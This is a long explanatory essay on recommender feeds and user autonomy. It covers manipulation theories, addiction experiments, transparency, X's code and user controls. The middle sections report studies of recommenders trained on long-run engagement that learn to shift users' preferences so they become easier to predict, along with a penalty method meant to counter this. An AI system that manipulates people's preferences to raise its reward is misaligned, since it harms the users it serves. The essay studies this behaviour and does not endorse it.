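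Krook and Blockx also suggest that recommenders may keep people from forming second-order desires at all, by encouraging a "voyeuristic" kind of engagement in place of active wanting. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports survey evidence against the strongest form of this claim. More than half of 1,933 American smartphone users felt they used their phones too much, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. These people had second-order desires about their phone use but weren't acting on them.

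The two feeds differ for Nora once she changes her mind. Suppose she decides to give up celebrity gossip but still can't resist it when it appears. In the chosen feed, she deletes the topic and the gossip is gone the next day. In the inferred feed, the gossip stays for as long as she keeps clicking on it, so she has to overcome the impulse before the feed stops triggering it. If she never wants to change anything, the inferred feed reduces her autonomy very little.

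### Learning about oneself from a feed

Brown thinks authenticity involves both acting on the desires one endorses and understanding oneself, because people can't follow their deepest desires without knowing what they are. He argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires but can help people discover them.

His main real-life example is Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters. Spotify had also suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Her friends and family might not have been able to tell her this, since viewing and listening records can contain things people don't tell those close to them.

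The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about oneself in this way. His example is a wristband that predicts its wearer's emotions from her tone of voice. If she relies on the band's prediction to say that she is angry, she has stopped making up her own mind. Brown replies that House didn't simply accept the algorithm's output, but used the recommendations as a prompt for a question that she answered herself.

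People can also misread why they see something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she behaves like a conservative, and as a result she spends less time with her relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, rather than because of how she behaves.

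Krook (2025) is more pessimistic in *Building Serendipity into Recommender Algorithms on Online Platforms*. He compares personalised recommendations to a mirror that shows people what they already like, which leaves them less room to change. House's experience suggests that the mirror is imperfect, because recommendations showed her something she had not yet recognised in herself. Neither Brown nor Krook measures how often recommendations broaden or narrow people's view of themselves.

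Nora's inferred feed might introduce her to something she would later endorse but can't ask for now, such as letterpress printing, which she would love but has never heard of. The chosen feed is still better at serving the second-order desires she already has.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Nobody designed Nora's inferred feed to deceive her. Whether it manipulates her depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

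Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares this definition with several others. Some accounts emphasise that the influence is hidden, and others that it exploits a weakness or ignores a person's reasons.

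Hidden influence is objectionable because people can't consent to it and may fail to resist it. Nora knows her feed is personalised, but may not know that gossip appears mostly after eleven at night because that is when she clicks on it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that many AI systems may already count as covert, because people understand so little about how they work. But few people understand how a map app chooses a route, and that alone doesn't make the app manipulative. Secrecy also isn't the whole problem if Nora learns about the pattern and still can't stop clicking.

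If manipulation means exploiting a person's weaknesses, whether a recommender manipulates someone depends on the post. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching after losing interest because of the hours they have already put in. A system trained on watch time could learn to favour such series even if nobody at the company had heard of this mistake, known as the sunk cost fallacy. By this account, the pottery posts don't manipulate Nora, but gossip that works on her only when she is exhausted might.

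On a third account, an influence is manipulative if whoever exerts it is indifferent to whether it gives the other person good reasons to act. This requires neither secrecy nor the exploitation of weakness. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly argues that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. The account fits the inferred feed well. If the feed's score consists only of predicted engagement, a click from interest and a click from exhaustion count the same. However, the account may cover too much. A songwriter who wants a hit may not care whether listeners have good reasons to hum the chorus, yet few people would call a catchy tune manipulative. One could reply that a songwriter doesn't adjust the tune to each listener's weak moments, but that reply again makes manipulation depend on exploiting weakness.

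The chosen feed is harder to call manipulative on any of these accounts. Nora knows the rule that selects the posts because she wrote it, and it reflects her own reasons. If the author of a post wrote a misleading headline to exploit her curiosity, the headline would manipulate her in both feeds, but only the inferred feed might have selected the post because the headline works.

### Manipulation without intentions

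Susser and colleagues' definition requires intention, which a ranking model seems to lack. Carroll and colleagues propose a less demanding sense of intention, in which a system intends something if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses this definition and stresses that such a system need not reason as a human does.

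Carroll and colleagues also describe a more specific test by Ashton, inspired by criminal law. A system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An ordinary ranking model arguably meets these conditions for clicks. It could have shown Nora another post, it receives a record of what she clicked, it predicted the click, and its training rewards such predictions. But to intend to exploit her tiredness, the model would have to represent something like tiredness and foresee the effect of using it. Researchers usually can't read a model's internal workings well enough to tell whether it does.

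A strict definition, which requires intent, would therefore say that the feed exploits Nora without manipulating her. The distinction makes little practical difference to her, but it matters more for the company, whose staff do have intentions. If they learned that the feed was exploiting tired users and left it running, they would at least be reckless. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do, whether or not those systems count as having intentions.

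They also distinguish intention from incentive. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would earn more reward in training. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because the system may have too little data to learn it, but incentives help identify where problems might arise.

### Making users easier to predict

A system that earns its reward over a long period has one such incentive. Suppose Nora clicks on 18 of the 60 posts she sees each day. If she became a devoted follower of celebrity news, her tastes would be easier to predict and she would click on 36. To change her tastes, the system would have to fill her feed with gossip for ten days, during which she would click on only 12 posts a day.

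A system that maximises today's clicks would never start using gossip to change a user's tastes, because it would lose six clicks on the first day. Over 30 days, however, her present tastes would produce 540 clicks, while changing them would produce 840 (120 at first and 720 later). A system trained on the monthly total could therefore learn to change her tastes without having any concept of them. It would only need data in which weeks of gossip tend to come before weeks with many clicks.

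*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on simulated users. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and users get more from items that lie closer to their own direction. Users also gradually adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy.

Some preferences make a user's choices more consistent. Suppose half the items in a feed match a user perfectly and are worth 1 to her, and the other half are worth 0. Under the simulation's formula, a user in one region of the circle would choose a matching item 73% of the time, and a user in another region 98% of the time. A system can therefore get more engagement by moving users towards the second region.

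The researchers compared three recommenders. They measured engagement by users' preferences at the time, then evaluated the same choices by the preferences users started with and by those they would have developed with a feed of random items.

| What the recommender maximised | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
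| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximised long-run engagement got 31% more engagement than the one trained on immediate rewards. But judged by the preferences its users had at the start, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The system trained on immediate rewards also shifted preferences, though less, so a company can't remove the problem just by training that way.

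The last row of the table shows the proposed remedy. An earlier paper on the method, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), calls it a "safe policy", one that stays within a range of behaviour its designers trust. The company first trains a model on past choices to predict how people's preferences would change under a new recommender. It then trains the recommender to score well on all three standards in the table, so that the recommender is no longer rewarded for shifting preferences far from where they started, or from where they would have gone without it.

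A real company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a recommender using only preferences inferred from simulated choices. The penalty still worked, and judged by users' starting preferences, their choices scored 5.61 with it and −1.24 without it. In the main comparison, however, the penalty cut engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised long-run system. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company probably wouldn't see it that way.

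The standards are also debatable. A feed of random items is an odd substitute for life without a recommender, because people left to themselves don't choose at random. If Nora came to love opera, that would count as a loss when judged by her starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

### Evidence outside simulation

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-run system would act on its incentive, so their simulation shows that the problem is possible, not that it is common. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Other models have similar limits. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), researchers either take a theory of how preferences change from earlier work or learn one from data. If they take it from earlier work,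 their simulation can't confirm it.

There is better evidence that recommendations change people. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, the algorithmic feed changed whom people followed and some of their political opinions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a six-week experiment by Liang and Willemsen, in which a tool that nudged Spotify users to explore had a lasting effect on their profiles. Neither result shows that a system had learned to change people because the change made them easier to predict.

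To test that, a company could train one recommender on immediate rewards and another on long-run rewards, assign users to them at random, and measure which group's tastes became narrower and more predictable. Kuaishou already trains on the time between visits, but its published results cover how much people used the app, not how their tastes changed. Outsiders would need a company's permission to run such a test on its system, and companies have little reason to agree when the result might embarrass them.

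Preference change also complicates the comparison between Nora's feeds. If she wrote the instructions for the chosen feed after a year with the inferred one, she might have asked for gossip because seeing so much of it had made her like it. Her endorsement would be sincere, but it would be weaker evidence that the inferred feed had served her well.

### Habit, self-control and clinical addiction

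Someone who checks the football scores every morning has a habit, meaning that checking them today makes her more likely to check them tomorrow. The habit may be harmless if she would choose it again. She has a self-control problem if she spends more time on the scores than she would have chosen in advance. Economists often use "addiction" to mean a habit combined with a self-control problem.

The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, in which people persist in a behaviour despite harmful consequences and have difficulty stopping. It doesn't list social media addiction, and researchers still disagree about how to define it. Lawmakers call some design features addictive, but this is a claim about the product rather than a clinical diagnosis of its users.

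The phone survey by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song was part of an experiment on addiction in the economists' sense, which they first reported in a paper also called *Digital Addiction* (2021). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and used an app to record their screen time. They studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, the experiment offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. The group used the apps 56 minutes less per day than others, a fall of 39%. The gap was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. The temporary cut made later use less attractive, as one would expect if the apps are habit-forming.

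To measure self-control, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and most people couldn't immediately override a limit once they had reached it. The tool was optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were also willing to give up $4.20, on average, to keep the tool for three weeks, even though all it could do was restrict their app use.

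The researchers treated the 22 minutes as a cautious estimate of the direct effect of self-control problems. Habit makes the effect larger, because overuse today increases the desire to use the apps tomorrow. Using a model that included both, they estimated that self-control problems accounted for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

Participants varied widely around that average, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They had volunteered for a study of phone use, and the researchers had guided them through setting limits, so a tool hidden in a menu would probably have less effect. The experiment included only adults and took place before short videos had spread to most platforms.

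The 31% also doesn't measure the effect of recommender systems. The experiment didn't change the ranking of any feed, and it included web browsers, which people use for many other things. People can lose track of time in a chronological feed or a group chat too.

### Whether regret proves compulsion

Many people wish they used their phones less, but Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want* argues that this doesn't prove compulsion. Most people also say they want to sleep more or drink less, and we don't call every gap between intention and behaviour an addiction. The essay reserves the word for people who can't make their second-order desires, their desires about what to want, effective. It argues that most phone users can regain control by deleting an app or changing a setting, without treatment or withdrawal. It concedes that being able to take such steps doesn't rule out addiction, since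 alcoholics also pour away their alcohol and then relapse.

The experiment partly supports this reply. Allcott and colleagues didn't rely on regret alone, because participants restricted their future use and gave up money to keep doing so. But people who can cut down with a timer aren't helpless, so most of them don't resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. However, the timer was stricter than those built into most phones, which people can override at once. The experiment therefore shows that many people can follow their second-order desires with firm outside help, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would do alone.

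Cosmos Institute accepts that such measures may not help some users. The 13% with more than 100 minutes of unwanted use a day are the obvious place to look for them, but time alone isn't enough for a diagnosis. Someone could waste two hours a day and still keep her job and friends, while someone else might neglect a child with much less use.

People can also benefit from social media they overuse. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. They cite estimates that a single platform provides those users with between $50 billion and more than $300 billion in value a year.

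Nora could lose as many hours to the feed she chose as to the one inferred from her clicks, since the posts are the same. Allcott and colleagues suggest separating addictive features from those that are only engaging by what people would choose in advance. People would want to keep an engaging feature and would rather do without an addictive one, even if they use both. Nora asked for ten gossip posts a day in the chosen feed, so by this test they are only engaging there. Classifying the same ten posts in the inferred feed would require asking her, preferably in the morning, whether she wants them there that night.

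## Helping users understand the ranking

Nora can hardly object to a pattern she doesn't know about, such as being shown gossip mostly late at night. The usual remedy is transparency, which can mean at least four kinds of disclosure.

| Disclosure | What it contains | What it lets someone do |
|---|---|---|
| General account of the system | What the system predicts and how it turns the predictions into an order | Judge whether the company's aims are acceptable |
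| Reason for one recommendation | Why this person saw this post | Spot a mistake, or avoid misreading the feed |
| Inferred profile | What the system has concluded about one person | Check whether it is right |
| Outside access | Data, code or test results for researchers and auditors | Find effects that no single user could see |

Meta's public page on the Facebook feed lists the time of day among the signals it uses. Nora could learn from this general account that the hour may affect her feed, but not that it leads the feed to show her gossip. She could learn from a notice on one post that she often opens such posts at this hour. A profile might show that the company thinks she likes celebrities. Researchers with access to many people's records could check whether the feed generally shows more gossip to tired users.

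Telling users why they see a post can also correct a wrong inference. Farah, the progressive Muslim in Brown's example, would have had no grounds for thinking that she behaved like a conservative if she had known that the system showed her posts based on her neighbourhood.

### Why the real reason is hard to give

Suppose a film service recommends a sailing documentary to a woman who has watched a nature series, a courtroom drama and, most recently, a baking contest. Its model represents each title with two learned numbers, which are (0.7, 0.5) for the documentary. It represents her taste with the average of the numbers for the titles she has watched, weighted toward recent ones, which is (0.48, 0.63). The dot product of the two pairs is 0.65, the highest score of any title she hasn't seen.

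That is the real reason for the recommendation, but it would mean nothing to her. The service has to pick a title so that it can show her a line beginning "because you watched" instead.

| Watched title | Numbers | Weight | Match with the documentary | Contribution to the score | Score if she hadn't watched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking contest | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Courtroom drama | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
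| Nature series | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

Of the three titles the viewer has watched, the nature series is the closest match to the recommended documentary, and "because you watched the nature series" would sound right to her, though the series accounts for only about a tenth of the documentary's score. The baking contest contributes most to the score, but removing it would raise the score, because her other two titles match the documentary better. Removing the courtroom drama would lower the score most. A service could defend naming any of the three, and she couldn't tell from the notice which method it had used.

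All three notices would also omit the influence of other viewers. The documentary's numbers (0.7, 0.5) come from what thousands of strangers watched before and after it. In larger models, the influence of one watched title can depend on all the other titles the user watched, so even the contributions in the table would be approximations.

The learned categories may not have names either. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes a part of X's system that sorts some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. The published code shows how the system forms these communities, but not what any of them means. X could accurately tell a user that she resembles community 81,204, but that wouldn't help her understand the ranking. Participants in the industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up said that companies can often add explanations as a separate step in the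 ranking process. Such a step can produce a readable explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches how the system calculated the ranking.

### General accounts

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms that use recommender systems to set out the systems' "main parameters" in their terms and conditions, in plain language, with any options for changing them. Platforms must include at least the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees. The law firm Freshfields explains that they must also give the relative importance of parameters such as watch history and location, but needn't list every parameter. A 2023 post on Verfassungsblog called the article "some progress" at a time when companies revealed little about their recommendations.

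Article 27 requires the description to appear in the terms and conditions, which are the same for everyone, so they don't explain why Nora saw a particular post. The description also only has to be in words, so a company can say that comments are important without revealing whether one counts as much as two likes or thirty.

Meta's page is more detailed and gives examples of the thousands of signals that Facebook considers, including the phone's battery level. One model predicts whether a user's reaction to a Page's post will encourage the person who runs the Page to share more. A post can therefore rank highly partly because of its expected effect on someone else, which few users would guess.

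The page sorts the most-used models into three groups by how well they identify posts that people value, but lists them alphabetically within each group. It leaves out the weights and the results of Facebook's tests comparing different sets of weights. Meta also says less about the signals it uses to find problematic posts, so that people can't evade them. That is a good reason to be vague about a spam filter, but withholding the details also prevents people whose posts Facebook has wrongly demoted from finding out why.

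### Notices and lists of interests

Facebook and TikTok offer notices that explain why a user is seeing a post. Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* welcomed TikTok's tool as a limited step but found its explanations as narrow as those companies give for advertisements. A one-line notice doesn't show how much the stated factor affected the ranking or which other videos the system considered.

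Outsiders can catch some false notices with test accounts. For example, a notice that a video was recommended because of an account's comments is false if the account has never commented. Vague notices are harder to fault. "This video is popular in your country" may be true, but it is equally true of thousands of videos the system didn't choose.

In December 2025, Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, which shows users the profile it has inferred for them. The feature began with Reels, the app's short videos, and later expanded to the Explore page and the main feed, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). In an example from Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025), an AI-generated summary lists a user's recent interests as "creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation, and skateboarding", followed by a list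 of topics the user can edit. TikTok's comparable tool uses generic categories such as travel, according to Search Engine Land.

Users can easily check a list of topics, because they know whether they like skateboarding. But the list can describe only the part of a profile that fits into topics. If a user watches skateboarding videos mainly for the falls, or only after midnight, a ranking model can learn this from their behaviour, but the list will still show only "skateboarding". The list also puts the system's data into words, and users can't tell how closely the ranking follows those words.

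X is testing a different kind of profile, for people who post. Social Media Today reports that a random group of users can download the labels that X has applied to their account or posts over the past month and that might limit their reach. These labels can explain why an author still gets likes from regular readers but has stopped reaching new ones. Antipov (2026) describes in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* how a post with certain labels, such as one for spam, can stay visible to the author's followers while X stops recommending it to strangers. In September 2026 X also began telling users when local laws have reduced the visibility of their posts (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*).

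### What X's code shows

X has published far more of its ranking code than Meta or TikTok. In an early reading, CSMaP described the first release, in March 2023, as "highly redacted". X updated that code substantially in July 2023 and September 2025, then published a rewritten system in January 2026. PPC Land reports that Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks.

Bekavac and Mayer examined the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back until they reached its origin or something missing from the release. They found 13 such gaps. One of their examples is a reply by a paying user, shown to someone who doesn't follow him. The code shows that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. By default, the system then lowers the reply's score twice, once because the viewer doesn't follow the author and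 once because it is a reply, which leaves 56% of the score.

The ranking model receives the author's paid status, but the model isn't in the release, so readers can't tell whether paying raises the score. The published code sets all 30 ranking weights to zero, and the real values are stored elsewhere. X's language model, Grok, can label posts as spam or "low quality", but the release contains neither Grok's instructions nor a definition of the labels. Another label records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts the comment. But the system can record how many posts of each leaning it shows each user, and outsiders can't see whether X uses those counts for anything else.

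Even careful readers can also misunderstand published code. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of paying authors by up to four. Some code from that period is still in the 2025 release, but the main feed no longer runs it. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in such code, and would have counted them as gaps if they hadn't checked which parts were in use.

In August 2026 X published the ranking weights for the newer system, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. According to Antipov, the release also includes X's code for training its ranking model, along with synthetic data and small configurations that outsiders can run. X has good reason to withhold the real training data, which would consist of users' behaviour. Without that data, outsiders can study how the system learns but can't reproduce what it has learned about Nora.

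Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, suggested that users give the code and their own account data to a language model and ask what affects the visibility of their posts. This could work well for fixed rules, such as an age limit or a label. It is less reliable for the ranking model's predictions, because the code doesn't contain them and the language model could easily produce a convincing guess.

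Even the complete code wouldn't show how the ranking affects people. The Knight First Amendment Institute made this point about the boost for paying authors in 2023. Doubling a post's score doesn't double its audience, because readers' reactions affect what the system shows next. Only the company could measure the gain in reach, with an A/B test. Researchers can try to simulate such effects. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* rebuilt the 2023 system and estimated that changing the weights would barely reduce unreliable sources' advantage, and might even increase it. The estimate depends on the simulated users behaving like real ones.

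Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it has published. In July 2026, TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk had promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to compare it with the running system.

### Whether explanations change anything

The workshop participants found no strong evidence that transparency or explanations affect retention, mainly because few tests exist. At one unnamed platform, adding notes of the form "person X also clicked Y" increased retention, engagement and people's exploration of new content. The platform attributed the gains to the social nature of the notes, which seems plausible, since knowing that a friend clicked on something is a reason to click on it. The result is therefore weak evidence that people understood the ranking any better.

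People can like an explanation without learning from it. An internal Facebook review in 2021 noted that the press and the public had generally received the company's "Why am I seeing this" notices well. In a more recent experiment, 120 people read descriptions of the explanations on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X and rated them for clarity, trust and usefulness. People who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, and this mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. The notices may therefore be least helpful to people who know little about algorithms, who need them most. But the participants were judging hypothetical situations, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone used a feed differently afterwards.

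A better trial would show notices to a random group of users for a few weeks, then ask all users in the trial to predict what their feed would show them after they watched a particular video. If the notices worked, the users who saw them would predict better. The trial could also measure trust, but more trust wouldn't necessarily be a good sign, because a convincing but false notice might raise it, and an honest one might lower it by revealing that a post came first because it was likely to start an argument.

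Explanations can also come from outside the company. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) presents a method for estimating how far a feed follows a user's past behaviour, applies it to data from real TikTok users, and argues that it could produce more detailed explanations than platforms now give. These explanations wouldn't depend on a company's honesty, but they too would be summaries made afterwards, because they would infer the reason from patterns in the feed.

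### Knowing without being able to act

Users who learn why they see a video may still be unable to stop seeing others like it. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that the most effective way to reject a topic on TikTok, marking videos as "Not interested", is hard to find. After their test accounts stopped using it, the unwanted topic dominated many of their feeds again.

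The objection is strong against notices and lists that come without controls, but weaker against disclosure to people who can put pressure on a company. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the law's transparency rules depend on oversight bodies to be effective, and that disclosure to these bodies is essential for understanding risks that add up across many users. Nora, for example, sees only her own feed, so she could never discover that a ranking change had harmed one user in a hundred.

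Auditors and users need different information. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) recommends tailoring disclosures to their audience and gives the example of a hiring algorithm described as fair. A general description won't reveal that its training data favour one group, so auditors need the data and the code. For a feed, Bekavac and Mayer suggest combining code with audits of what people see. An audit can show that a feed favours one side in politics, and the code and settings can help show whether this comes from the choice of candidate posts, the weights or a boost for paying accounts. A court could use that evidence to distinguish what the company did from what its users posted.

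The Digital Services Act doesn't mention source code, but regulators can require very large platforms to explain how their recommenders work. Bekavac and Mayer could do their audit only because X had chosen to publish its code. They also acknowledge a common criticism of audits, that outsiders do the work of documenting harms while the company keeps the power to fix them. Regulators can change that by enforcing the rules. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

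## Giving users control over the ranking

Once Nora knows that her feed shows celebrity gossip only late at night, she may want to change that. A user control is a setting or button that directly changes what the user sees later. Cunningham and colleagues don't count likes as controls, because other people can see a like, which makes it partly a message to them.

The table orders controls by how much of the ranking they change.

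| Control | Example | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting one item | Pressing "Not interested" | How many similar posts to hold back |
| Muting a topic or word | Hiding posts that mention "steak" | The order of everything else |
| Resetting the profile | Refreshing TikTok's For You feed | How to rebuild the profile from new behaviour |
| Describing the feed in words | "More funny content, less politics" | What the words mean and how much they count |
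| Switching off profiling | A chronological feed | Which feed people get if they don't choose |
| Choosing someone else's ranking | A custom feed on Bluesky | Which posts and data the other ranker can use |

Meta's *User Control* suggests that vegetarians hide suggested posts containing words such as "steak". A word filter misses a photo of a steak with no caption. A user can also reset her profile, but if she goes back to clicking on gossip that night, the new profile will soon resemble the old one.

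### How many people use them

Most platforms at the industry workshop said that no more than a few percent of their users use any ranking control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed.

An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, shows how much the default matters. When people had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did so, while 35% left the counts hidden when Meta hid them by default.

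Suppose 1,000 people get a version that shows the counts by default, and 1,000 similar people get one that hides them. Seven people in the first group hide the counts, and 650 in the second bring them back. If both groups want the same things, about 343 people in every 1,000 keep whichever setting Meta gives them, so the default determines the outcome for about a third of users.

The figures don't show what those 343 people want. They may be indifferent, not know about the setting, or have a mild preference that isn't worth the trouble of acting on. So neither the 0.72% nor the 35% is a reliable estimate of how many people want hidden counts. The 650 do show that many people will change a setting when they notice its effect and dislike it. But like counts affect how a post looks, not where it ranks, and people notice a missing count much more easily than a missing post.

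People can't use controls they don't know about. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who knew about it, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. According to Meta's documents from 2022, young users found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notification settings. Some platforms have tried introducing controls at sign-up, prompting people to use them or putting them on every post, and one found that such changes could increase use as much as tenfold.

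### Whether the buttons work

Some people may also have tried the buttons and given up. Mozilla's 2022 study *Does This Button Work?* used data from 22,722 YouTube users. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommended video. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, chosen at random for that volunteer.

Engadget reported that "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective of these controls, preventing 43% of unwanted recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, the dislike button 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

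Liu, Wu and Resnick got a very different result when they ran test accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or the American political right, and then repeatedly used one method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. No method significantly reduced the topic's recommendations in the list beside a playing video, although watching the 40 videos hadn't added many there either.

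The two studies tested the button under different conditions. The test accounts rejected a video from a fixed list of channels whenever one appeared on the homepage, and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally and may have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected. The 88% is therefore closer to what the button can do when someone uses it relentlessly, while the 11% is closer to its effect in ordinary use.

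Kaplan and colleagues ran a newer test on TikTok. They found a way to copy one account's viewing history onto others, so that the accounts could start with the same history and then behave differently. In the first trial, all the accounts had a history of watching cooking videos.

| What the account did next | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
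| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from that of a new account with no history. The button therefore outweighed the viewing that came just before it. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button did better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five. But users have to find it in the share menu or by holding a finger on the video.

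The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again. The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after 200 videos of skipping, and in five of 15 after 200 videos of pressing "Not interested". If someone has started to enjoy cooking videos again, TikTok is right to bring them back. But a man trying to give up sports betting may have pressed the button because he expected to weaken, and his request will sometimes stop working if he starts watching betting videos again.

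Test accounts may not show how well the buttons work for real people. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* examined data obtained under EU privacy law and found that the recommender may ignore explicit actions in some audits.

### How a sentence can change a ranking

Buttons can reject a video but can't easily convey what someone wants instead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose a way to add written requests to an ordinary recommender. Their formula extends the usual weighted sum of predictions:

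$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \text{base score}(u,i) + w \cdot v(u,i,r)$$

Here *v* estimates how well item *i* satisfies the request *r* of user *u*, and *w* is the weight of the request. The simplest way to find *v* would be to ask a large language model about every item, but a service with a billion videos would have to ask a billion questions each time someone typed a sentence. The researchers do most of the work in advance:

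1. One language model invents requests that film viewers might make, such as never wanting to see war films.
2. Another language model reads a request and a description of a film, and scores how well they match. The researchers collected 220,000 of these examples.
3. They train a two-tower network to approximate the scores, with one tower for requests and one for films.
4. The service computes and stores the list of numbers for each film.
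5. When a user types a request, the service computes one new list and compares it with the stored ones.

This is fast enough to search the whole catalogue, so a request can bring in films that the usual recommender left out, instead of only reordering its selection. For "movies with a green ogre", the system's first two suggestions were *Shrek 2* and *Shrek*.

In practice, Carroll and colleagues got better results by combining items' positions in the two rankings instead of their scores. Suppose the base recommender puts a war epic first, a heist film second and a quiet drama third, and a request for something gentle reverses that order. If the request counts for 70%, the drama's weighted average position is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 and the epic's is 2.4, so the drama goes first. If the same request counts for only 30%, the epic goes first. A company could therefore offer a text box but give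 it too little weight to change the ranking noticeably. The researchers suggest that platforms could let users set the weight.

They tested the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests, in varying order. The weight on requests was 0.995.

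| Average | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Control over recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and interest could easily be due to chance. Several participants liked being able to ask for a mood that no genre captures, and one kept her request vague because she didn't want to get exactly what she asked for.

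The study is encouraging but very small. The participants were film enthusiasts, some of them personal contacts of the researchers, and they received $20 for half an hour. People casually opening an app may be less willing to write. Carroll and colleagues report no loss of engagement, but they measured it by how many films people marked as interesting, which is weak evidence of how often people would return over several months. Most of the films were also well known, so the language models' training data probably included information about them, which wouldn't be true of a newly uploaded video. The system also can't yet handle requests about the whole feed, such as Nora's for 30 posts about pottery and ten about celebrities.

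### Written requests on large platforms

Several large services introduced language-based controls in 2025 and 2026.

| Service | Introduced | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | November 2025, as a test | Describe one separate feed |
| Instagram | December 2025 | Type topics to see more or less of |
| Threads | February 2026 | Publish a request that lasts three days |
| X | April 2026 | Have Grok build timelines around chosen interests, for a fee |
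| Google Discover | August 2026 | Ask for more or less of a topic or website |
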